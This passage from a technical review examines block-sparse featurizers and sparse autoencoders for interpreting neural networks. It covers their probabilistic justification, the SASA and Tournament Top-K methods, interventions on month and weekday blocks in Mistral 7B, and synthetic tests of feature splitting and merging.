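$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x-D\theta\|^2\;+\sum_{\text{inactive}}-\log(1-\pi)\;+\sum_{\text{active}}\big(-\log\pi+\log V\big).$$

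The density inside the ball is $1/V$ everywhere, so an active block costs the same wherever its coefficients lie. Switching a block on replaces one term by the other and adds

$$\log\!\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,V\right).$$

Apart from a constant, the two sums therefore equal this amount times the number of active blocks. Multiplying everything by $\sigma^2$ gives the penalty $\lambda$ from the earlier formula. Statisticians call this kind of prior spike-and-slab. The spike is the probability of being exactly zero, and the slab is the even spread over the ball.

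The shape of the slab determines the penalty. Fel and colleagues note that a Gaussian slab penalizes large coefficients as well as the number of active blocks. A prior that has no spike at zero and whose density falls off exponentially with the length of the coefficient vector gives the group lasso penalty.

The derivation justifies counting blocks but does not determine the penalty per block. Suppose $\pi$ is 0.01 and the ball is a disc of radius 1. The penalty for switching a block on is then $\log(99\times3.14)\approx5.7$. In units 20 times as large, the same disc has radius 0.05, and the penalty becomes $\log(0.78)\approx-0.25$, which would favor switching blocks on. The sign can change because the derivation compares the probability of being exactly zero with a density, and densities depend on the units. This has no practical effect on the vanilla and Grassmannian versions, because the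 user sets $k$ directly.

The derivation also takes the dictionary as given. It identifies the most probable code when the blocks are already known, so it is not evidence that training finds the right blocks.

### Reading a block

Selecting blocks by length leaves the basis inside each block arbitrary. If we apply any rotation $Q$ to a block's coordinates, replacing $E_j$ with $QE_j$, $c_j$ with $Qc_j$ and $D_j$ with $D_jQ^\top$, the candidate code becomes $Qp_j$. Its length is unchanged, so the same blocks are active. The contributions are also unchanged, because this is a case of the within-block ambiguity. The reconstruction error and the group lasso penalty are therefore the same for every rotation.

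Changing a block's basis by anything other than a rotation can alter which blocks are selected. On the floor from the first example, the vector (3, 4, 0) has a code of length 5 in every basis of perpendicular unit atoms. With the atoms (1, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0), its weights are about −2.33 and 6.67, and the code has length 7.06, so the block would rank higher even though it contributes the same vector. Unlike the vanilla version, the Grassmannian version excludes this case. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* multiplies a block's length by the size of its decoder matrix before ranking it, which corrects for long atoms but not for atoms that aren't perpendicular.

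Since single coordinates have no fixed meaning, Fel and colleagues interpret an active block using the length and position of its code. The length indicates how strongly the feature is present, like the value of an ordinary latent, and the position indicates which variant is present. To interpret the position, they collect the block's contributions $D_j\theta_j$ from all inputs that activate it and run a principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the contributions vary most. For images, they use the first three principal coordinates as the amounts of red, green and blue with which to colour each image patch. For one DINOv3 block, the colours change smoothly from the bottom of an arch to its top, in both viaducts and church arcades.

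Like the SVD in BK-SVD, PCA only picks a convenient basis. If the contributions are spread evenly around a circle, every direction in the plane has the same variance, so any two perpendicular axes are equally good. The meaningful quantity is then the angle, not either coordinate.

The lighting blocks in DINOv3 illustrate both readings. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models under a simulated sun, moved the sun around and above them, and ranked the blocks by how closely their contributions varied with the lighting. The length of one block followed the scene's brightness at every height of the sun, and another block tracked the amount of shadow. Both responded to all twelve models, so they do not depend on a particular object. However, Fel and colleagues compared only the block's length with the known brightness, and a single latent could in principle follow brightness just as well. The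 evidence that this feature needs several dimensions therefore comes from the coloured images and is less precise.

### The subspace-aware autoencoder and BK-SVD

Dalili and Mahdavi developed a similar model for language models, the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA). It computes $p_j=E_jx$ for each block, keeps the longest, and minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i-D\theta_i\|^2+\lambda\sum_j\|D_jE_j\|_*,$$

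where the second term is the nuclear norm penalty described earlier. Apart from this penalty, it is close to the vanilla featurizer.

SASA and the older joint algorithm both alternate between choosing codes and improving atoms, but they carry out each step differently.

| | SAC and BK-SVD | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Partition | estimated again in every round | fixed before training |
| Choice of blocks | one at a time, with a refit after each | all at once, by length |
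| Weights | refitted for each signal, then updated by the SVD | computed by the encoder |
| Update of the atoms | best subspace for one block at a time | a small step for all active blocks together |
| Data used for an update | every signal that uses the block | a batch of 4,096 activations |

Choosing all blocks at once can select the wrong ones when blocks are similar. Suppose an activation is $3a+c$, where the unit vectors $a$ and $c$ are perpendicular and belong to blocks A and C. A third block, B, is perpendicular to $c$ but contains a direction 60 degrees from $a$. If the encoder scores each block by the length of the activation's projection onto it, as in the Grassmannian version, the scores are 3 for A, at least 1.5 for B and 1 for C. An encoder that keeps the two highest-scoring blocks therefore picks A and B and misses C. Block orthogonal matching pursuit picks A first, subtracts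 $3a$, and then finds C.

A free encoder can learn to respond less to A when computing the code for B, but it cannot remove all such interference when the dictionary has more atoms than the activations have dimensions. The guarantee for block matching pursuit on sufficiently separated blocks therefore does not carry over. Dalili and Mahdavi leave the case of several simultaneous features to future work.

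A gradient step can also raise the error on the signals it uses, which an SVD update never does. In return, SASA can handle far more data. It was trained on activations from 300 million word fragments for GPT-2 and 500 million for Mistral 7B, whereas the synthetic tests of BK-SVD used 5,000 signals. Running Mistral 7B to obtain the activations took about 25 times as long as training SASA on them.

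To revive unused parts of the dictionary, SASA trains individual inactive coordinates to reconstruct the remaining error. This step favours the coordinates with the largest positive values, so it depends on the basis within each block even though block selection does not.

### A block for curves

Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian featurizer with 16-dimensional blocks on activations from InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Much was already known about how this network represents curves. Earlier researchers had found neurons in its early layers that each respond to curves of a particular orientation, and ordinary autoencoders found latents for some of the orientations in between. When Fel and colleagues showed the network synthetic curves at 1,800 orientations, one block was active for all of them.

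This is the block described earlier. Its contribution is a sum of waves, and the first three account for 89% of the variance. The first wave repeats every 360 degrees as the curve turns and gives the curve's orientation. The second repeats every 180 degrees and the third every 120 degrees.

The contribution traces a closed loop as the curve turns. Any closed loop can be written as a sum of enough waves, so Fel and colleagues checked whether the higher-frequency waves could be an artefact. They kept only the first wave in the block's input and replaced everything else with noise of equal strength.

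| Share of the variance | First wave | Second wave | Third wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own response | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% |
| The block's contribution | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% |
| First wave plus noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The higher waves are stronger in the network's response than in the block, so the featurizer did not create them. Fel and colleagues interpret them as symmetries the network learned, and suggest that neurons whose response repeats every 180 degrees read the second wave.

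The noise test does not rule out a simpler explanation. If many neurons each respond to a narrow range of orientations, their combined response must contain higher-frequency waves, because a single slow wave cannot form a narrow peak. The waves would then be another description of the known curve detectors and need not be separate variables. Intervening on the second wave alone and observing the later layers would help decide between these explanations. Under either explanation, the block combines in one unit what is otherwise spread over many neurons or ordinary latents.

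The tests on DINOv3 are harder to interpret because nobody knows the right answer. For each image class, Fel and colleagues looked for the single block or latent that best detected it, and blocks outperformed latents at every sparsity they tried. But the detector could use whichever direction inside the block worked best, so a three-dimensional block had more freedom to fit the class than a single latent.

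Fel and colleagues also used blocks to change images produced by the generator SDXL. They prompted it for a pretzel and set the pretzel block to different positions taken from real activations. The pretzels came out twisted, braided or knotted in different ways. The examples show that positions inside a block can affect what a model produces, though they don't include a numerical comparison.

### Word families in GPT-2

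Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity suits language less well than images. Dalili and Mahdavi tested block sparsity on language, using 4,096 blocks of six latents for layer 7 of GPT-2. Twenty blocks, or 120 latents, could be active at once. They compared SASA with three kinds of ordinary autoencoder that had the same number of atoms and about the same number of active latents, and were trained on the same text.

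Two of the four measures, absorption (defined earlier) and member prediction, use ten families of words, such as weekdays, countries, colours and animals. Member prediction measures whether the units that detect a family also indicate which member is present. For the interpretability score, a language model writes a description of each unit and then uses it to predict which new texts activate the unit. The reconstruction score rates GPT-2's predictions after its activations are replaced by reconstructions, on a scale where the original activations score 100% and zeros score 0%.

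| Measure | SASA | Best ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Family absorption (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Member prediction | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Interpretability score | 83.2% | 88.4% |
| Reconstruction score | 98.7% | 99.7% |

The difference in reconstruction looks small, but SASA's shortfall from 100% is about four times as large.

The absorption result arises partly because the test treats each block of six latents as one unit, so it ignores any shifting of a concept between latents in the same block. A second benchmark scores every latent separately, using the first letters of words as concepts. SASA scored 11.3% on it and the best ordinary autoencoder 21.7% (lower is better). But this lead depends on the settings. With 60 active latents instead of 120, one ordinary autoencoder beat SASA (9.1% against 10.7%), and with twice as many atoms, another did (13.2% against 16.6%).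 A drawback of scoring latents separately is that rotating a block's coordinates could change the score without changing what the model reconstructs.

For families, SASA's advantage was more consistent. At the original dictionary size, it had lower absorption with 60, 120 and 240 active latents, but the gap shrank from 26 percentage points to nine. With 240 active latents in a dictionary twice as large, the gap nearly disappeared (58.1% against 58.6%).

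Member prediction used either one block or up to six ordinary latents, so each method had at most six numbers. However, a unit qualified only if it responded to at least half of the family's examples. A latent that responds only to Monday would normally fail this requirement, even though it identifies Monday perfectly. The test therefore shows that SASA's family detectors contain more information about the members than the ordinary dictionary's family detectors do, but not that the ordinary dictionary as a whole lacks this information. Raising the limit from six latents to 24 reduced the gap from 17 points to eight.

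These measures also do little to penalise merging several features into one block. One SASA block responds to weekdays, months, years and seasons, and each category occupies its own region of the block. If the categories never occur at the same word, the combination is reducible by Engels and colleagues' definition, so the block may contain several features. It could still have low absorption for each category and predict the members well. Its interpretability score is more likely to be lower, because one description has to cover all the categories. Dalili and Mahdavi give a similar explanation for SASA's lower score.

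### Months and weekdays in Mistral 7B

Interventions can test whether a language model depends on what a block represents. Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA on activations from layer 8 of Mistral 7B, using 4,096 blocks of eight dimensions. They picked the block that best distinguished month names from other words, and did the same for weekdays. In the month block, the average positions of the twelve months form a ring in calendar order.

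The first test used prompts that repeat a sentence but stop before the weekday, such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". Mistral 7B normally completes these with a weekday. The researchers removed the part of the activation at "Monday" that lay in the weekday block's subspace, and measured the total probability of all weekday names as the next word. They used 112 weekday prompts and tested months the same way with 192 prompts.

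| What was removed | Probability of a month | Probability of a weekday |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| The selected block | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| The second-best block for the concept | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| The block for the other concept | 84.7% | 88.9% |
| A random subspace of the same size | 86.1% | 90.0% |

Subtracting a random vector of the same length as the removed part also had almost no effect. The selected blocks thus contain information that the model relies on, though a probability above 40% means that the model has other sources of this information too.

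In the second test, the researchers replaced the month or weekday with an unrelated noun such as "lamp" and added twice the block's average contribution for the concept. This raised the probability of a month from 5.6% to 78.7%, and that of a weekday from 5.0% to 80.1%. The effects were also specific to the concept, since adding the month vector to sentences written for weekdays raised the probability of a month to 56.8%, but that of a weekday only to 8.7%.

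This second test adds a single fixed vector, so it treats the block as one direction. Both tests count all months or all weekdays together, and neither checks whether moving within the block changes March into April. Dalili and Mahdavi also did not run these interventions with an ordinary autoencoder for comparison. The results show that the blocks are useful for control, but not where a block should end, because a subspace containing the relevant directions and part of an unrelated feature could also pass the removal test.

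### Multimodal and robot models

Group sparsity has a different meaning in work on CLIP, a model that gives an image and its caption similar vectors. Most latents of an ordinary autoencoder trained on these vectors respond only to images or only to text. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, add the penalty

$$\sum_i\sqrt{z_i^2+w_i^2},$$

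where $z$ is the code of an image and $w$ the code of its caption. If the image uses one latent with weight 3 and the caption another with weight 4, the penalty is 7. If both use the same latent, it is only 5. During training, the method also hides the same random latents from both inputs.

Kaushik and colleagues classified the images of a standard ten-class dataset by comparing each image's code with the codes of the class names. Accuracy rose from 65.7% to 84.2%, compared with 91.6% for CLIP's original vectors. Each group consists of one latent's values for two paired inputs. The atoms are still single directions, and the dataset's pairs determine the groups, so the method does not discover blocks of atoms.

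*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* applies vanilla block-sparse featurizers to models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In one experiment, the researchers edited a few features at the noun that named the object in the instruction, to make the robot pick up a different one. The robot completed the redirected task in 56 of 60 trials with three-dimensional blocks and in 45 of 60 with ordinary latents. The edits used an average of 2.3 blocks or 2.5 latents, but 2.3 blocks contain about seven coordinates.

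When the researchers edited the image representation instead, ordinary latents transferred better to new scenes than blocks did. Latents reproduced 97.3% of the effect of replacing the activations outright, compared with 84.6% for blocks. The edits required an average of 36 latents or 20 blocks, and the 20 blocks contained about 61 coordinates in total.

Another block became active when a robot recovered from a failed grasp. The researchers used it to find similar moments in the training data and excluded them, removing about 1.4% of the training signal. The retrained robot took much longer to reopen its gripper after a failed grasp. The paper gives two sets of figures for this delay, an increase from 3.1 to 12.9 seconds and one from 1.9 to 14.3 seconds. In 20 trials without induced failures, the robot completed its task every time.

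## Do the learned blocks match the true features?

The true features of a real network are unknown, so researchers test block-sparse featurizers on synthetic data built from features they chose. Fel and colleagues placed 128 features in 128 dimensions. Half are straight lines, and the rest are circles, discs, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls and helices, each in a randomly oriented subspace of two or three dimensions. All features have the same average strength, so that a large Swiss roll doesn't dominate a small circle. Each of the 300,000 training vectors is the sum of four features, with no added noise.

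They matched each feature to a block and scored the match by $R^2$, as in the earlier comparison with grouped atoms. Let $m_i$ be the true contribution of feature $i$ to a vector, $\hat m_i$ the block's contribution and $\bar m_i$ the average true contribution. Over all vectors that contain the feature, the score is

$$R^2_i=1-\frac{\sum\|m_i-\hat m_i\|^2}{\sum\|m_i-\bar m_i\|^2}.$$

The three block-sparse featurizers averaged between 0.93 and 0.97. An ordinary autoencoder averaged about 0.53, although it could use as many atoms as the feature had dimensions. An oracle that knew the active subspaces and only had to fit the coefficients reached 0.99. (Without noise such a fit should be exact, so the last 0.01 probably reflects some detail of the fitting.)

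A low score can come from how a model combines its subspaces, even when the subspaces themselves are good. Fel and colleagues also tested a mixture of factor analysers, a model that assigns each vector to one subspace and averages over several when the assignment is uncertain. It scored 0.38 because it averaged four features where it should have summed them. Starting from the same learned subspaces and adding their contributions instead raised the score to about 0.88.

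### Why a similar test gave 0.77

Jerpelea and Ananthram used synthetic data with the same dimensions, but their mean score was only 0.77. The two studies trained different models. Jerpelea and Ananthram used only the Grassmannian version, always with three-dimensional blocks, while Fel and colleagues tried a range of settings for each version and reported the best. In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) rebuilt the test and ran all three versions at one size, three times each.

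| | Fel and colleagues | Chang and Krutsylo | Jerpelea and Ananthram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | best of a sweep (256 of width 4 for vanilla) | 256 of width 4 | 256 of width 3 |
| Vanilla | 0.93 to 0.97 for all three | 0.97 | not tested |
| Group lasso | as above | 0.93 | not tested |
| Grassmannian | as above | 0.87 | 0.77 |

At the same size, the vanilla version beat the Grassmannian one by ten points, probably because the Grassmannian encoder projects the whole vector onto each block and so picks up part of the other active features. If the subspaces point in random directions, a three-dimensional block picks up on average 3/128 of another feature's squared length. Three other active features together add an error of 9/128, or about 7%, so even a Grassmannian featurizer that had found the true subspaces exactly would score only about 0.93. The vanilla version has a separate encoder,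 which can learn to cancel some of this interference.

Interference thus accounts for about 0.07 of the second study's 0.23 shortfall from a perfect score. Block width may explain some of the rest. A three-dimensional block has only enough dimensions to hold a three-dimensional feature, so it loses part of the feature as soon as one of its directions drifts towards something else. The model also lacked the learned scale $\gamma$, and the training schedules may have differed, but nobody has varied these settings one at a time.

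### One block or two, depending on the seed

Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten featurizers on the same data, changing only the random seed. Lines, spheres, helices and tori almost always had a block that reproduced them well. The other shapes had one in some runs but not in others. The researchers then counted how many blocks each feature needed to reach an $R^2$ above 0.8. Features needed one block, two blocks or more than eight, and the researchers counted those needing more than eight as lost. Every feature needed only one block in at least one of the ten runs, so no feature was impossible to recover.

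Blocks from two runs mostly matched one to one, meaning that matched blocks were active on the same vectors. The match was weaker for features that tended to split. Results were similar on the dataset with correlated features. A block without a counterpart in another run is therefore suspect, and this check also works on real activations. However, agreement between runs does not prove that a block is right, because an objective that favours a wrong answer pushes every run towards it.

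When two blocks shared a feature, their subspaces were usually close to perpendicular, and each represented a different part of the feature. For a helix, for example, one block could represent the plane of the turns and the other the direction of the axis. By contrast, when an ordinary autoencoder covers a circle, each atom represents a different arc.

Such a division fits the data badly. Suppose a feature contributes (2, 2, 1) to a vector, block A holds the first two directions and block B holds the third. Using A alone leaves a squared error of 1. Using both represents this feature exactly but leaves only two of the four active blocks for the other three features, so one of them is left out. If that feature is equally strong, omitting it gives a squared error of 9. The featurizer therefore gets a lower error by using A alone, and a single block holding all three directions would reduce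 the error further.

To see how the division arises, Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Around the third pass through the data, both blocks in a pair began to respond to the same feature, and their subspaces overlapped about twice as much as those of random pairs. The subspaces then moved apart. The researchers suggest that each block learns only from the vectors that activate it, so small differences between the two grow. Once each block covers variation that the other misses, removing either one would raise the error. They say they do not fully understand the process.

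Splitting persisted with 128, 256 and 512 blocks, even though 128 blocks would have given each feature exactly one. Allowing six or eight active blocks instead of four made splitting worse. With eight, every feature was split, which is to be expected because four active features can then use two blocks each without exceeding the limit. Neither the extra training for inactive blocks nor gradual changes in the number of active blocks was an important cause of splitting.

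Splitting was rarer in the synthetic test by Dalili and Mahdavi described earlier. With 16-dimensional blocks, even 16-dimensional features needed only 1.2 blocks on average to cover 90% of their subspace. Their model has a separate encoder, and they trained it on about 12 million activations, 40 times as many as the other studies used. Their measure was also more lenient, because they counted the blocks needed to span a feature rather than the blocks that became active for it.

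Dalili and Mahdavi also checked the 500 most active blocks of a GPT-2 model for overlap. For each pair of blocks, they took the largest cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other. The median was 0.13, and only 0.16% of pairs exceeded 0.5. This makes near-copies unlikely but does not rule out splitting, since the two parts of a split feature are nearly perpendicular.

### Making overlapping blocks compete

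Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced splitting by changing how the featurizer selects its active blocks. Their rule, Tournament Top-K, works as follows for each vector:

1. Rank all blocks by the length of their codes, and accept the longest.
2. Take the next block and compare it with the blocks already accepted. If it overlaps with one of them by more than 0.1, skip it and credit the accepted block with a win. Otherwise, accept it.
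3. Repeat step 2 until $k$ blocks are active.
4. If the overlap between two blocks ever exceeds 0.5, give permanent priority to the one with more wins. Whenever the two compete again, leave the other out.

The overlap counts only directions that the blocks use. If two blocks share a feature and only one can be active, that block has to reproduce the feature alone, so training adds the directions it lacks. Different vectors activate different blocks, so at first both grow towards the full subspace. Their overlap then passes 0.5, and one of them keeps the feature.

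A single threshold would not work because many pairs that overlap early in training later settle on different features, and at first they look just like pairs that are splitting one feature. The low threshold is therefore reversible, and the competition starts only after about 16 passes through the data.

On the dataset with correlated features, the rule raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90. (The mean $R^2$ given earlier is also 0.77, but the paper describes this figure as a share.) The test favours the rule in two ways. First, the researchers could examine pairs whose true features they knew, which is impossible with real activations. Second, the true subspaces had random orientations, so few overlapped strongly. If two real features share directions, the rule could stop their blocks from being active together even when both features are present.

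### A theorem for a single feature

The training objective can also discourage splitting. Dalili and Mahdavi's rank penalty does this in the single-feature case described earlier, where the activations $h$ are spread evenly over a sphere of radius $t$ in a $d$-dimensional subspace $V$ and only one block can be active. If $0<\lambda<t^2/d$ and the blocks are large enough, every optimal solution uses a single block, which spans $V$.

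The proof compares the penalty with the quality of the reconstruction. Let $W_j=D_jE_j$, so that block $j$ reconstructs $h$ as $\hat h=W_jh$. Let $M_j$ be the average of $hh^\top$ over all activations, with zero in place of those that go to other blocks. These matrices add up to $(t^2/d)P$, where $P$ is the projection onto $V$, so no $M_j$ has an eigenvalue above $t^2/d$. It follows that

$$\operatorname{tr}(W_jM_j)\ \le\ \frac{t^2}{d}\,\|W_j\|_*.$$

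Summed over all blocks, the left side is the average of $h^\top\hat h$. The total penalty is therefore at least $\lambda d/t^2$ times this average. Putting this into the loss and completing the square gives

$$\text{loss}\ \ge\ \mathbb E\,\|\hat h-ch\|^2+\lambda d-\frac{\lambda^2d^2}{4t^2},\qquad c=1-\frac{\lambda d}{2t^2}.$$

A single block with $W=cP$ makes the squared term zero and reaches the bound. Two blocks that split the sphere cannot reach it. Each part would contain some of the variation in every direction of $V$, so all eigenvalues of both $M_j$ would be strictly below $t^2/d$ and the first inequality would be strict.

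For a circle of radius 1 and $\lambda=0.4$, one block gives a loss of 0.64. If one block takes the points closer to the horizontal axis and another takes those closer to the vertical axis, the loss is at least 0.79. Without the penalty, the two arrangements would have the same loss, because two blocks that each span the whole plane also reconstruct every point perfectly. The vanilla and Grassmannian featurizers don't have this penalty, so the theorem does not apply to them.

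Dalili and Mahdavi do not extend the result to sums of features. Whichever block is active receives the whole activation when only one feature is present, but when there are several, the encoder must pick the right set of blocks from a mixture. There is no guarantee for an encoder that picks them all at once. A theorem for sums would also have to rule out merging, which the penalty does not discourage.

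The theorem describes the best solution for unlimited data but does not show that training reaches it. A companion result bounds how many activations are enough to estimate the subspace, but the bound is very loose. For a plane in 768 dimensions, with 10% error and 95% confidence, the bound is about 530,000 activations, even though any two activations that point along different lines determine the plane when there is no noise.

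### Several features in one block

Merging barely lowers the $R^2$ score. Jerpelea and Ananthram found merged blocks with up to three straight lines. Suppose such a block reproduces three perpendicular lines perfectly. When one line is present, each of the other two is also present with probability 3/127, and its contribution then counts as an error. The average error is 6/127, so each line still scores about 0.95. Fel and colleagues let several features match the same block, whereas Zelnik-Manor and colleagues used each block only once. An average of 0.97 is therefore strong evidence against splitting but weak evidence against merging.

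Blocks can also merge features from different networks. Jerpelea and Ananthram built a block version of the crosscoder, an autoencoder that learns one shared code for two networks and a separate decoder for each. In synthetic data where some features belonged to only one network, a block often held a feature of the first network together with an unrelated feature of the second. A single latent could represent both only if they always had the same strength, but a block can use one dimension for the first network and another for the second. Reserving some blocks for each network made this much rarer.

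In real networks, merging is harder to establish. The GPT-2 block for weekdays, months, years and seasons may hold one feature or four. Chang and Krutsylo looked for mixed blocks in DINOv3 by training vanilla featurizers with 75 blocks of 12 dimensions. For each block, they took six image regions that activated it strongly and grouped them into three pairs. AI reviewers, blind to which method had produced the regions, found that both regions showed the same type of object, part or material in only 60% of pairs. In one example, none of the three pairs had anything specific in common. Blocks chosen for birds or doughnuts also responded to fingers, sky and other unrelated regions.

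However, 75 blocks are too few to represent everything in photographs separately, so some merging was unavoidable. The result is weak evidence about dictionaries with thousands of blocks. Regions that looked unrelated to the reviewers might also share a property that DINOv3 uses but that has no common name.

Splitting seems to occur in real networks too. Chang and Krutsylo took the difference between an object's activations and those of its surroundings, and measured how much of it a block could reproduce. For vanilla featurizers, the best single block reproduced 23% on average, and four blocks together reproduced 45%. This measures splitting only indirectly, because an object's shape, colour and texture may be separate features. Jerpelea and Ananthram report more direct evidence from DINOv3 and CLIP. Most features were spread over several blocks, and the researchers had to remove quite a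 few blocks at once to see an effect.

### Three causes of a wrong block

A learned block can be wrong because the data do not determine the right one, because a different one scores better on the training objective, or because training stops at a poor solution. More training can help only in the last case. Researchers can tell these causes apart on synthetic data, where the true dictionary is known.

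#### The data do not determine the block

The test is whether a different dictionary can obey the same limits and fit equally well. With three straight lines and three-dimensional blocks, the lines can share one block or have one each, and both arrangements fit perfectly. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two arrangements, so choosing between them requires a further assumption, such as that blocks should be as small as possible.

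Here the objective even slightly favours merging, because about 0.2% of vectors contain two of the three lines, and putting both in one block leaves room for another active block. The data do count against splitting a feature between two blocks, because with four active blocks for four features, a split makes the fit worse.

#### The objective prefers another answer

One can test for this by comparing the losses of the true and learned dictionaries under the same limits. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) did so for ordinary autoencoders in *Sparse but Wrong*. Their data had 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on average, but the autoencoder could use an average of only five latents. The learned dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true one. The learned atoms contained parts of features that tended to occur together, which let five latents reproduce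 some of the features that had no latent of their own. A better search would not have found the true features, because their loss was higher.

Another test is to start training at the true dictionary and see whether it stays there. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried this in a smaller example with five features, two of which were active on average. When they allowed only 1.8 active latents, training moved the atoms away from the true features. They also prove that when the number of active latents is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum. Nobody has published the same tests for blocks, but the number of active blocks is just as uncertain in real networks.

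A comparison of learned blocks with true features must include the encoder. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 ordinary autoencoders on data with 256 features in 64 dimensions, where each sample was a sum of at most about eight features. All the autoencoders reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full dictionary. The cosine between a typical feature and its closest atom ranged from 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the setting. Neither doubling the training time nor training on small random batches helped. Plascencia suggests that trained autoencoders may not reach the minimum of the sparse coding objective.

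That may be true, but the search still may not be the problem. With 256 latents for 64 dimensions, an autoencoder can copy its input by using one latent for the positive side of each direction and another for the negative side. About half of the latents are then active for any input, and with the strongest sparsity penalty, between 45% and 48% were. The true features need far fewer active latents, but a one-pass encoder may be unable to compute those codes accurately. If so, copying has the lower loss for this kind of autoencoder, even though the true dictionary would have the lower loss with ideal codes. Fixing the decoder to the true features and training only the encoder would show whether the problem is the search or the encoder.

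#### Training stops at a poor solution

If the true dictionary has a lower loss than the learned one under the same limits, the search has failed. This happened with the mixture of block sizes described earlier. Chang and Krutsylo provide similar evidence for blocks of equal size from a synthetic test, in which they trained a vanilla featurizer with additional information about which features were present and what each one contributed. The mean $R^2$ rose from 0.968 to 0.982, and every feature scored above 0.90 in all three runs. Unexplained variance fell from 2.6% to 2.0%. Ordinary training had therefore missed a dictionary of the same size that fitted the data better and had better blocks.

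On DINOv3, by contrast, guidance worsened the fit. When Chang and Krutsylo used outlines of labelled objects to guide featurizers with 4,096 blocks, the share of variance explained fell from 80.4% to 76.9%. A failed search cannot explain why the unguided model fits better. Either the objective favours blocks that do not correspond to objects, or labelled objects are not the units that DINOv3 uses. Without knowing the true features, we cannot tell from the loss which explanation is correct.

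Another way to detect a failed search is to change only the path that training takes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two autoencoders that both ended with the correct number of active latents, 11. The one that started with 20 active latents found the true features, but the one that started with two still had many wrong atoms at the end. Both had the same data and final objective, so the second autoencoder had become stuck.

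Comparing methods on the same data can also narrow down the cause. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. Three types of autoencoder explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A fourth type recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data. That version was therefore informative enough to recover the features, so the other three types must have failed on it because of their objectives or their training.

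The loss of the true dictionary is unknown for real activations, but we can compare the losses of different runs. If runs with lower loss agree more closely on their blocks, an imperfect search probably causes much of the disagreement between runs. If runs with the same low loss still disagree, more training is unlikely to settle which blocks are right.
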